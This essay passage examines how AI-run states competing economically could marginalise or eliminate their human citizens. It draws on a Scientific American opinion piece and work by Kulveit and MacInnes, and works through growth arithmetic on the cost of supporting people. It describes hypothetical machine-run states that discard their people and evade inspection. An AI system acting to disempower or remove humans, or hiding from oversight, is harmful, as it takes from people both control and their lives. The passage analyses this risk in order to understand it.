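Even a government that wanted to look after its people might find it hard to compete with one that didn't. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, imagines two AI-run states whose human citizens no longer contribute much to the economy. One satisfies its citizens' every wish. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, so it becomes stronger. It might then take over the first state and eventually get rid of its own people.

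How quickly this would happen depends on how much it costs to support people. Suppose a harsh state and a generous state start at the same size, and each would grow 10% a year if it reinvested everything. The harsh state reinvests everything, while the generous state spends a fifth of each year's growth on its people and so grows 8% a year. After a century, the harsh state is more than six times as large as the generous one.

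The result is very different if the cost of looking after people doesn't grow with the economy. If the generous state keeps spending the 2 units a year it spent on its people in the first year, however rich it becomes, the harsh state never gets more than 25% ahead. People could live comfortably forever without making their state much weaker, as long as they didn't insist on a constant share of its wealth. But they would have less protection if the states were competing for a fixed amount of land, because the land people live on could put their state at a permanent disadvantage.

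Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar worry about countries that limit AI to protect their citizens' influence. If other countries don't follow, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least say. They cite MacInnes and others, who argued in 2024 that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory". States could agree on minimum protections for people, but each would have to trust the others to comply, and a state run by machines might be hard to inspect.

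The Scientific American article recommends that people try to stay economically relevant. That would protect them from this kind of competition only while their work was worth what it cost. A state that gave people jobs machines could do better would be paying to support them, just as if it sent them cheques, and a harsher rival could avoid that expense too.

The article ends more hopefully, noting that bacteria survived after animals evolved. Machines don't need oxygen or organic food, so perhaps they could mine the outer planets and leave Earth to us. But machines might not depend on people the way animals depend on bacteria, which the article says are central to how the living world works.
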